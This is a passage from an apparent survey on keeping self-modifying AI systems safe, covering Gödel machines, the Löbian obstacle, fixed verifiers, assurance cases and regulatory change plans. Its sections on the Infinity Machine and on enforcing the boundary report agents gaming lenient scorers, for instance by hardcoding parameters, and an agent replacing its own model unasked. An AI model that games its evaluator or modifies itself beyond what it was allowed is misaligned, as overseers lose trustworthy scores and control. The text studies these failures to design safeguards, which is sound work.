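One theoretical design gives up the fixed verifier altogether. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that checks rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function. The searcher looks for a proposed rewrite together with a proof that

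u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current code),

where u is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life, with the cost of computation taken into account. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the rewrite. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a valid rule of inference, so no false step can slip in.

The condition is hard to meet because its right-hand side includes the value of everything the current code might go on to discover. Suppose a machine has a million steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. One rewrite would raise this to 1.1 units per step, or 1.1 million in total, but delete the proof searcher. If the current searcher would find a way to double the reward after another 10,000 steps, keeping the current code would earn 10,000 + 2 × 990,000 = 1.99 million. The condition is false, so the machine keeps looking. If the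 searcher would never find anything better, deleting it would be the right choice. Schmidhuber's later overview, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), confirms that the design allows rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

No practical version exists, partly because the machine needs true axioms about its environment. For a system that talks to people, those axioms would amount to a model of human behaviour, which runtime model checking also lacks. Finding proofs is slow too. Generating every possible proof in order of size takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short proof-writing programs first and is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. The machine must also ignore any change it can't prove to be an improvement, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently rich proof system leaves some true statements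 unproved.

Schmidhuber isn't worried by this last limit, since people can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This seems too dismissive, because engineers routinely accept changes based on tests. Wu and colleagues' statistical version of the Gödel machine does the same, with a stated risk of error.

A proof also can't add a requirement that people left out of the utility function. The permission programs described earlier saved 11 units by skipping a full check. If utility counted only finished tasks and cost, and unauthorised actions never led to a penalty, a valid proof could show that the system should remove the check.

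### Löb's theorem and the trust problem

The Gödel machine also raises a problem with a system's trust in its own proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. To trust its successors, the first agent must be able to prove that their conclusions will be true.

Let T be a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". One might expect T to be able to prove □P → P for every statement P, meaning that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed otherwise:

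If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove □P → P only when it can prove P anyway. The argument uses three standard facts. If T proves X, then T also proves □X. T proves that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y. And T proves □X → □□X. The argument also uses a self-referential sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). The proof starts by assuming that T proves □P → P.

1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → P), so by the first two facts it proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □P).
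2. By the third fact, □ψ already gives □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □P.
3. With the assumption, T proves □ψ → P.
4. This is exactly what ψ is equivalent to, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that T can't prove its own consistency unless T is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove, for any action b,

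the successor does b → □safe(b).

What it needs before it can approve the successor is

the successor does b → safe(b).

The missing step is □safe(b) → safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to do all of its successor's checking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. If T proved this step for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including cutting a car's brake lines, and the rule would exclude nothing.

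The agent can't use the fact that a successor relies on T to prove in general that the successor is safe. This is true even if the successor is safe, and even if it is an exact copy of the agent or the agent itself tomorrow. The agent can still approve a successor for other reasons, for example if the successor can only choose among a few actions that are each provably safe in T.

A Gödel machine has the same problem whenever the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites whose usefulness the new code will have to prove. A rewrite that only speeds up one routine may avoid the problem, because the machine might be able to prove directly that its future behavior would differ only in speed.

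### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

One way is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Start with T₀, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, then build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄. But the chain ends after five generations, and each generation can prove less than its parent, which is odd for a system meant to improve itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that technical constructions can avoid the obstacle, but they regard the puzzles as only partly solved. They also leave open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when outcomes are uncertain.

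Another way is to accept high probability instead of proof, but the risk of failure can then build up over generations. If each of 100 successive agents has a 99.9% chance of being trustworthy given that its parent was, the chance that all of them are trustworthy is about 90%. Someone also has to justify the 99.9% figure.

A third way is to approve a successor if it keeps the same rule and the same proof system, without trying to prove that its actions will be safe. This is easy to check because it depends only on the successor's code. But no generation can then change its logic, even to one that people would consider better.

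A fixed outside verifier works like the third way, except that the agents cannot change the rule. Every agent in the chain must submit a proof with each action, and a separate checker allows the action only if every line of the proof is valid. Nobody has to prove □safe(b) → safe(b) inside T, because neither the agents nor the checker approves an agent based on its future proofs. People provide the missing step when they decide that T is reliable enough to act on. They may have good reasons, such as a century of mathematical experience with similar systems, but those reasons lie outside T.

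The system then can't on its own replace the checker with a faster or more powerful one. This is a modest sacrifice for safety, since checking a proof takes far less work than finding it.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to most current self-modifying AI, which relies on tests rather than proofs. A system with a statistical gate can gather evidence about a replacement gate, for example by running both on updates that people have already labelled good or bad. But if the system also supplies the labels, the results are no longer independent evidence about the new gate.

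### Hyperagents

The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on a fixed, handwritten step that sets what they should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make that step editable too. Their hyperagent is a single Python program that can change all of itself. It contains both the task agent, which does the work, and the meta agent, which edits agents. This avoids an endless series of editors, each added to improve the one before.

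The process starts with a simple hyperagent, whose meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The rounds then follow the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop, favoring parents with high scores and few children.

The researchers ran the process for 100 rounds on two tasks together. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, and the other was to write the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. The table gives the median results of five runs on unseen test tasks. In the "fixed editor" runs, the original meta agent made every change.

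| Task | At the start | Hyperagent | Fixed editor | Existing handmade solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting acceptance, accuracy | 0% | 71% | 0% | 63% |
| Robot reward design, score | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.213 | 0.348 |

The starting score of 0% is misleading because the first agent's only failure was not giving its answers in the required format. Part of the gain came from learning that format. The test set had just 100 papers, so the 71% accuracy has a margin of error of about nine points, and the lead over the handmade reviewer is uncertain. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 14.2% to 30.7%.

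A better test of the editable editor is whether its improvements carry over to a new task. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on the first two tasks and, with the editor frozen, had them produce agents for grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. In 50 rounds, the best agents went from 0% to 63% accuracy, while the original editor had a median gain of zero. Transferring only the evolved editor gave a gain of 62 points, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 10. So the system had become better at making improvements, at least from a low starting point. The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs with everything editable. After 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

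The editors' additions to the code included a record of scores across generations, a memory of which changes had worked, and a check for lopsided predictions. In one case, the check flagged an agent that accepted 99% of papers, with 49% accuracy, and a correction raised its accuracy to 63%. In the terms of self-adaptive software, the system was writing its own monitoring and knowledge components.

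The system still couldn't change how it was scored. The evaluator, the test data, the underlying language model and the number of rounds stayed outside the program. So did the rule for choosing parents, except in one extra experiment, where the system started with random choice and could edit the rule. Its average score on the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the handwritten rule, though none of these differences was significant. Letting the system edit this rule is fairly harmless while the scoring is fixed, because a poor rule wastes rounds but can't make a bad agent score well. A learned shortlist in front of a model checker is harmless for the same reason.

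Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated containers with limits on time, memory and network access, kept people in charge, and released the logs. They hid the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that an agent could still game the training score. They also warn that self-improving systems could change much faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards like theirs may become strained or infeasible as such systems grow more capable. If a benchmark contains a human bias, the system will optimise for the bias too.

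The hyperagents paper describes its fixed evaluator as both a safety measure and a limitation. By its account, the evaluator prevents gaming and keeps runs comparable, but also stops the system from being fully self-modifying. The paper suggests editable evaluation as future work, given enough safety precautions. Its experiments don't support that step yet, because all the evidence that the hyperagents improved comes from an evaluator they couldn't edit. If they had been able to edit it, a rising score could have meant a better agent or an easier test.

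### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) treats the fixed boundary as a permanent design rule. It describes a system that searches for solutions to research problems and is divided into a "genome", which the system may rewrite, and a "kernel", which it may not. The genome includes the system's prompts, tools, skills, and the procedure by which it improves itself. The kernel contains the scorers, hidden test data, budget, version history, and anything else that would let an agent change its own score. Agents work in sandboxes that never contain the kernel's code, and the kernel scores their solutions in a separate sandbox without relying on their accounts of what they did.

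A gate in the kernel checks each change to the genome. It immediately rejects a change that alters any byte of a kernel file or touches more than 12 files. Otherwise the kernel runs the changed system on two sets of tasks, one of which plays no part in designing the change. It accepts the change if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. A person reviews any gain of more than 0.3, which is sensible because a sudden jump may mean that the system has found a flaw in the test. If the gate compares each version only with the last, losses within the 0.03 tolerance could still add up over successive changes, a problem known as bio-creep.

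The gate has had little testing. The system proposed one set of lessons it had written for itself, which raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but made the system about twice as expensive. The gate rejected it. The unmodified genome therefore produced all of the machine's research results, including four that Ganesan reports as advances on open problems in quantum information. He writes that he has no evidence yet that the machine improves itself on these problems. He made some of the most useful changes by hand.

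#### Flaws in a verifier that nobody can edit

Agents got around the scorers without editing them. Ganesan counts four cases in which they exploited a lenient scorer, usually within a single round. One task was to build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, and the scorer counted the network's parameters. An agent wrote four of the five parameters into the program as constants, so the scorer counted only one. Of 39 runs that beat their starting solution, eight owed some or all of the gain to a flaw that Ganesan later fixed.

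Hidden test data catches an agent that fits its solution to the visible examples. It doesn't expose a flaw in an exact program that decides whether a solution is valid, because the same program produces both the public and private scores. Reading the agents' notes was an easy extra check, and in two of the four cases the agents had described the exploit there.

The machine also has an autonomous mode, in which an agent chooses the problem and writes the verifier. Other agents and the kernel then check that verifier in three ways:

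- The kernel runs it on cases with known answers.
- A second agent tries to construct invalid solutions that it accepts.
- After the search, a third agent, which never sees the verifier, writes its own checker and tests the result.

In the first of three runs, the second agent found that the supposed record, a set of 215 code words, was out of date because a public set of 223 existed. This kept the system from claiming a false discovery.

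In the second run, all the checks missed a serious mistake. The task was to find a smaller sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any 31 inputs in order. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent that wrote the task reversed the scoring range, so 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The verifier rejected all 23 invalid networks built to fool it, but it ranked valid networks backwards. If an agent had found a network with 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as worse than the record and left it out of the report. No agent found one, and all three runs only tied the existing records.

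Ganesan had made the same mistake on an earlier task, so the error isn't limited to verifiers written by AI. A kernel protects a verifier from later tampering but also preserves any mistakes the verifier started with. The missing check, which is easy to add, is whether the verifier gives higher scores to the better cases among those with known answers.

#### Enforcing the boundary

Both projects rely on containers and file permissions, rather than instructions, to keep agents away from the evaluator. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, though he didn't search the records systematically. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports controlled experiments in which an AI agent on a routine maintenance task replaced its own underlying model without being asked. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent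 may modify a model at all and on how the results are evaluated and approved.

When the verifier is a language model, this means keeping its weights separate from those of the system it judges. In Slater's safety layer, for example, the Adjudicator is a different model from the chatbot it guards. If one model did both jobs, any update to the chatbot would also update its verifier.

### Whether a fixed verifier stays adequate

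Some verifiers remain adequate however capable the system becomes. The checker for sorting networks tries all 2³¹ inputs of zeros and ones, which takes about 15 seconds. By a standard result, a network that sorts all of these sorts every input. A much cleverer agent might find a better network, but it can't get an invalid one past the checker if the checker's code is correct. The same is true of a proof checker, and of the braking guard as long as the car's brakes and engine stay the same.

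With these verifiers, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and the requirement is complete. A test suite for a general-purpose agent has neither advantage. It samples a few situations and measures only an approximation of what people want. As with any update gate, the risk of accepting a bad candidate grows with the number tried. For a system that works to raise its score, the risk grows faster than in the earlier calculations, because the system doesn't pick candidates at random. Any weakness in the test lets the system get a high score with little effort, and a more capable system is more likely to find it.

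A fixed verifier can also miss risks from new abilities. If an agent that edits code later builds itself a payment tool, it can pass every test in its original suite and still be unsafe, because the suite has no tests of how it handles payments. A fixed verifier therefore has to check either everything the system might learn to do or a boundary that limits what it can do. Checking everything seems infeasible for an open-ended system. Checking a boundary is realistic for actions that pass through a few channels, such as payments or file access, but not for the effects of what an agent tells people.

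So the verifier will have to change as well, and some changes are safer than others. Suppose the system may add tests but never remove or loosen any. If V is the old verifier and N the new test, an update passes only if

V accepts it and N accepts it.

Every update that passes would also have passed V, so the system doesn't have to trust the new test, N. The worst a bad new test can do is reject good updates. This avoids the trust problem behind the Löbian obstacle, since nobody has to prove that the new test is reliable. Similarly, Slater's filter can only learn to block more.

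Under this approach, tests accumulate and may eventually block almost every update. Blocking every update is safe only while the current version is safe, and the permission programs stopped being safe once the rules changed. The approach also works only for pass-or-fail tests. A score that ranks candidates, like the one for sorting networks, cannot be tightened by adding a restriction, because any change to the ranking helps some candidates and hurts others.

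Loosening a test or changing a score therefore needs evidence from outside the system. People can supply it by running the old and new verifiers on cases whose correct ranking they already know, and by examining every candidate on which the two disagree. This takes little time if the verifier changes once a month. But Ganesan's agents sometimes found a new way around the verifier within a single round. If a system did so every day, people would have to repair the verifier about as fast as the system learned to exploit it.

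## Keeping the safety argument and the approval valid as the system changes

A hospital that buys an AI system, or a regulator that approves it, usually relies on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument covers one version of the system in a particular environment. If the system learns or its environment changes, parts of the argument may stop being true even though every guard and gate works as designed.

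### How an assurance case goes out of date

An assurance case connects claims to evidence through arguments (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). The claim might be that a robot rarely mistakes a hazard for something harmless. The evidence would be test results, and the argument would be the reasoning that links performance on test images to performance on the street.

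In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues describe a component that classifies objects correctly 87% of the time. Its engineers assume that it encounters a particular object once every 10 hours, so it would make a mistake about once every 77 hours, which they might accept. If the object starts to appear every 2 hours, the mistakes come about every 15 hours, even though the component has not changed. After retraining, the 87% may no longer hold, because it described the old model. Picardi and colleagues add that engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect the new model.

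A system that learns in operation keeps changing, so its assurance case can go out of date. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) call such learning "internal drift" in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense. They conclude that nobody should declare a system assured without committing to the work that keeps it so, such as revalidating it at intervals or after particular events.

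A change to the system may invalidate only part of its safety case. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes attaching to each piece of evidence an expiry date, the exact configuration it came from, and a list of what it depends on. For an agent that grants refunds, evidence that a separate server rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the model writes, depends only on the server, so it remains valid when the model is retrained. Evidence that the model explains the refund policy correctly expires as soon as the model is retrained. Srivastava has not validated the scheme.

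The list of dependencies is the weak point because it can be incomplete. If the agent gains a tool that issues store credit without going through the server, the evidence about the server is still accurate, but the server no longer limits what the agent can give away. The problem would go unnoticed unless someone had listed "no other way to pay customers" as a dependency.

### Ten requirements for lasting assurance

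Weyns and colleagues' ten requirements for perpetual assurance describe what is needed to keep such an argument up to date. The table applies them to an AI system whose weights, memory or skills keep changing. The right-hand column is a judgement based on the methods and experiments described so far.

| Requirement | Can a continually learning AI meet it today? |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep observing the sources of uncertainty | Partly. Engineers can log inputs, tool calls and saved notes, but rarely what people do with an answer |
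| 2. Use the observations to measure and reduce uncertainty | Partly. Engineers can estimate failure rates, but an update can make the old counts useless |
| 3. Handle several sources of uncertainty together | Rarely. If users, memory and model all change in one week, it is hard to tell which caused a failure |
| 4. Keep producing new evidence | Yes for scheduled releases, hardly for a note saved after every task |
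| 5. Work new evidence into the argument | Mostly on paper. Templates exist, with little testing |
| 6. Combine automatic evidence with evidence from experts | Yes, at the experts' pace |
| 7. Assure the tools, people and processes that produce the evidence | Yes for exact checkers, only partly for language models that act as judges |
| 8. Update the argument before the system operates beyond it | Yes if people control the release, no if changes take effect at once |
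| 9. Avoid disturbing the system's operation | Mostly. Testing a copy disturbs nothing, but a judge that reads every answer causes delay |
| 10. Keep the evidence readable for human auditors | Yes for notes and code. For weights, auditors can read the test results but not the change |

The seventh and eighth requirements cause the most trouble, for different reasons.

#### Getting the evidence in time

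The sensor network meets the eighth requirement with almost no extra work, because it checks each radio setting before switching to it. A developer who releases an AI in versions can also meet it by holding back each version until the tests and the safety argument are ready.

An agent that learns from every task has no such pause. Suppose it saves a note after each five-minute task, and revalidation takes an hour. If the requirement were applied strictly and the agent had to wait each time, it would work for 5 minutes in every 65. Testing its notes in weekly batches, as an update gate might, would avoid those waits, but the agent would then be frozen between weekly releases and would learn periodically instead of continually.

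Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may update without the application owner's control. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a recorded baseline. A new model can shift that reasoning so far that the monitor raises false alarms or misses real problems. The paper therefore proposes that the owner suspend the agent as soon as the provider releases a new version, replace the baseline, and put the agent back to work only after it passes validation again. The rule allows no exceptions for agents in the paper's first two tiers. It works only if the owner learns of the change in time and has another way to get the work done.

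When a system's surroundings change, evidence that it is safe in the new conditions nearly always arrives after the change. Picardi and colleagues describe a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, with a monitor that detects other voices. By the time a child's voice triggers the monitor, the recogniser is already processing speech that its safety evidence doesn't cover. Engineers can't prevent this gap, so the assurance case has to include a fallback that covers the period until people have assessed the change.

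#### Assuring the assurance tools

Weyns and colleagues illustrate the seventh requirement with a model checker, which someone must certify before its results can count as evidence at runtime. A model checker performs one precisely defined task, so certifying it once may be enough. A language model that scores an agent's answers is harder to certify, because its mistakes depend on what it is judging.

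Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, deals with this directly. An update may change the style of an agent's answers, and the judge may simply prefer the new style. For every update, Lonkar therefore wants a fresh sample of cases on which people compare the judge with a more trusted procedure, such as a panel that follows a fixed protocol. Let Dᴱ be the improvement that the judge reports on a case and Dᴿ the improvement that the trusted procedure finds. The judge's bias for that update is

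b = E[Dᴱ − Dᴿ].

If the judge reports an average gain of 6 points and its bias is 4 points, the real gain is 2.

Measuring the bias that precisely takes many cases. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the difference Dᴱ − Dᴿ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which Lonkar uses, 1,000 cases leave an allowance of about 17 percentage points at 97.5% confidence. Reducing the allowance to 2 points would take about 74,000 cases for a single update. Bounds that account for the spread of the errors would need fewer cases if the judge is usually right. The result is also only as reliable as the trusted procedure, since a panel that shares the judge's blind spot won't reveal it. Lonkar has tested this only in a stylised simulation, not on a real agent.

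Evaluators can also get worse over time. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that revising an evaluator with outputs it selected earlier may reinforce its blind spots with each round.

The requirement covers people as well as programs. Srivastava gives a safeguard credit only if someone has shown that it works under realistic failure conditions. An approval step that reviewers treat as a formality would get no credit, even if the records show that a person signed off on every action.

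### What survives retraining

Picardi and colleagues, at the University of York, ask how much of an assurance case engineers must redo after retraining a machine-learning component. Their group's earlier method, AMLAS, builds the case in six stages, covering scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Under current practice, engineers must repeat all six after any retraining. They propose a less laborious process, called transfer assurance, which they presented at a workshop in February 2023.

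The name comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep most layers of a trained network fixed and retrain the rest. When engineers first build the component, they search its assurance case for conditions that would invalidate the case if those conditions changed, and set up a monitor for each. Some monitors are simple, such as a moisture sensor that can warn that fog has made a road-sign classifier less accurate than its test results suggest. GPS can confirm that a car is on a British motorway, where a detected 30 mph sign is probably a misreading.

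If a monitor triggers, people assess how the change affects the case. Picardi and colleagues don't expect to automate this step, because it requires understanding the case and why the monitor exists. Instead of retraining the model, the engineers might ban the vehicle from foggy roads and narrow the claim to match. If they do retrain, they choose the method partly by how much evidence it preserves. To teach the model a new kind of object, for instance, they would justify the new data and labels, but might not need to re-examine the old data or the frozen layers.

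The saving is much larger for evidence about process, such as how people collected and labelled the original images, than for evidence about performance. A frozen layer still computes the same function, but the retrained layers after it can still suffer catastrophic forgetting. An accuracy test on the old task measures the whole network, so the engineers would have to run it again.

Picardi and colleagues considered only offline retraining, in which engineers retrain the model on a batch of data before putting it back into use. They write that they have no strategy yet for partial assurance of models that learn incrementally, which is the case that matters most here. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists certification over a system's lifetime as an open challenge.

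### Comparing each version with the last

Lee and colleagues offer a template for AI that changes continually. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. Four things support it:

- a formal procedure that controls changes and can roll them back,
- safety tests that show no statistically significant decline from the previous version or from another system,
- running safety indicators that stay within limits set in advance, and
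- records showing that someone revalidated and approved the updated case.

This comparison only requires showing that the update didn't make the system worse, which is easier than showing how safe the system is in absolute terms. But "no statistically significant decline" is a weak standard when there are few tests. If the old version passes 45 of 50 cases and the new one passes 40 of another 50, the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, although the pass rate fell by ten points. A better standard requires evidence that any decline is smaller than a stated margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and Lee and colleagues use such a margin in another of their templates. Their one case study, an AI reviewer of government tenders, applies that other template, so it doesn't test the one for continual change in practice.

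A simpler measure helps people find what to inspect. *RADE* (2026) runs consecutive versions on the same stored set of requests and calculates

D(t, t+1) = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A high value isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be right to decline more often. The measure also misses an answer that changes from correct to wrong, because both count as answering. And small values can accumulate. If each of 20 updates changes the outcome for 2% of requests, the last version may differ from the first on up to 40% of them.

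#### How acceptable losses add up

The same accumulation affects non-inferiority tests, and it is easy to miss in a system with two goals. ContaCT is software that examines brain scans for a blocked large vessel, a cause of stroke, and alerts a specialist. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, the study of bio-creep mentioned earlier, reports that ContaCT has 87% sensitivity (the share of real blockages it finds) and 89% specificity (the share of scans without a blockage that it doesn't flag).

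Suppose a regulator accepts an update if either sensitivity or specificity improves and the other falls by no more than 5 points. The manufacturer submits an update that lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The next update raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. With enough test scans to establish the differences, each update passes when compared with the version before it. But every pair of updates lowers both figures by 1.25 points. After 20 updates, sensitivity is 74.5% and specificity 76.5%, even though every update met the rule. The study's simulation of such proposals showed the same decline.

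Comparing each update with the original version stops this at the second update, which is worse than the original on both figures. But if real improvements raise both figures to 95%, an update that drops them to 86% and 90% still passes, because one figure is slightly higher than the original's and the other is only a point lower. In a simulation where proposed updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better, comparing only with the original worked about as badly as approving everything.

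The study's remedy is to compare each candidate with every version approved so far. This prevents the slow decline and protects later gains, but each update has to pass more tests. Comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance in that simulation, so the stricter rule gives up some average performance when most proposals are good.

Lonkar instead requires each update to improve on the current version in at least one main goal. The update must also stay within a set margin of a fixed reference on every protected ability, which could include refusing to write malware. If the margin is 1 point, then even after 500 accepted updates each protected ability is at most 1 point below the reference, provided that no test gives a wrong result.

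The reference eventually has to be replaced because the tests and the rules change, as they did for the permission programs. Lonkar allows people to replace it after a "bridge" test that compares the new reference with the old one. Each replacement can add to the loss. If each bridge allows a loss of 0.5 points, the total loss after four replacements is at most 3 points, including the 1-point margin. This limit depends on how often people replace the reference, not on how often the agent learns, so it suits a system that updates every few hours.

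Even a fixed reference version must be tested on current data. If hospitals start treating older patients, ContaCT's original 87% may no longer hold even for the original version, so testers should run the old and new versions on the same recent scans. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* cautions that some methods for shifting conditions control the error only relative to the best available sequence of changes, and that sequence could be poor.

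### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face the same problem as the engineers, with the added difficulty that they see a product only when its maker submits it.

#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval, and reviewed significant updates separately. In 2019 it suggested that manufacturers could describe future changes in advance. It published draft guidance on this in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

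A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has three parts: the planned modifications, a method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Akin Gump, *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2024). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review (StarFish Medical, *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*).

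ContaCT can serve as an example, although the plan described here is invented because the FDA authorised the software in 2018, before change plans existed. The modification might be retraining on more scans of the same type. The method might require tests on new scans that neuroradiologists have read, with limits on how far sensitivity and specificity may fall below those of both the original and the current version. The impact assessment might consider what happens if the software finds more blockages but also wakes specialists for more false alarms. A retrained version that passes the tests could go straight to hospitals.

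Adding information from patients' medical records would fall outside this plan. According to the study that describes ContaCT, such a change needs special care because the mix of patients and the gaps in their records vary over time. Using the software to look for bleeding instead of blockages would be a new medical purpose and would also need a separate review.

The FDA's 2023 draft guidance covered modifications that software implements automatically as well as those people make by hand, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. But in December 2024, Healthcare Dive still described the AI devices on the market as locked, and *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) identified only six devices whose updates involved retraining the model.

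#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or that alters its intended purpose.

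Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. An unplanned change counts as substantial if it affects compliance. After a weight update, the provider can usually find that out only by testing the updated system, so it needs new evidence even to decide whether a new assessment is necessary.

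Article 15(4) requires providers of these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed into later operation. For example, a lending system that learns only from the loans it approved has no data on which rejected applicants would have repaid. If it starts out too strict with one group, its own data will not correct the bias.

The definition in Article 3(23) has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers (National Law Review, July 2026). Until these duties apply, there will be little experience of how precisely a provider must describe a change for it to count as predetermined.

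#### Aviation in Europe

Aviation has not reached this stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) covers machine learning that assists people or works with them in a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It is presented as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, with formal rules to follow. The objectives address problems such as development errors, the quality of training and verification data, and unintended behaviour. Judging by their content, they seem to fit a model that finishes training before approval much better than one that learns in flight. NASA's learning F-15 was a research aircraft that flew under a guard, and certifying an airliner that learns would be a much larger step.

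### Whether regulators have adopted the self-adaptive solution

The regulators' approach resembles that of the sensor network's designers, who approved three radio settings in advance and let the system choose among them. Both set the range of permitted changes while people can still examine it, and both let the system change within that range without further approval.

The content of the approval differs, however. The network's designers could predict the effects of each setting, whereas the FDA authorises a kind of change and a method for testing the results before anyone knows what the retrained weights will be. A change plan is therefore closer to an update gate than to an adaptation space, and it has the gate's problems with small samples and unrepresentative tests. A certified update region would be closer to an adaptation space, but so far such regions are available only for small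 networks or small parts of large ones. The EU's wording is slightly closer to the operational design domain, because the provider has to determine changes in performance as well as in the system.

The claim also covers only some AI systems, because the FDA's plans apply to medical devices and Article 43(4) applies to high-risk systems. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users falls outside both unless it has a medical or high-risk use.

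Critics can object that approving changes in advance excludes open-ended learning, since nobody can list what it will discover. No plan would include the law firm's loophole-spotting model, or a useful ability that nobody expected. Keeping systems fixed also carries risks. *Regulating AI Adaptation* points to cases in which AI models that were never updated endangered patients.

The reply is that the exclusion is deliberate, because a reviewer can judge only what someone has described. The rules send anything else back for a new review rather than forbidding it, as the eighth requirement of Weyns and colleagues would. On this view, a medical device that discovers a new use should not act on it until people have examined it. Patients would wait longer for the new use but would be just as well protected. That seems right for a device with a narrow purpose and a manufacturer who controls each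 release.

It is less convincing for an agent that learns many small things as it works. The study of bio-creep notes that, under the FDA's 2019 proposal, a company would benefit from writing its plan as broadly as the agency allows. For a general-purpose agent, "learns from user feedback" could cover almost anything, including the lesson that refunds bring high ratings. A plan that broad would let the agent keep learning, but the approval would then depend almost entirely on the tests and guards named in the method. A narrow plan would keep the approval meaningful, but the agent would have to go back for review whenever it learned something its provider had not described.
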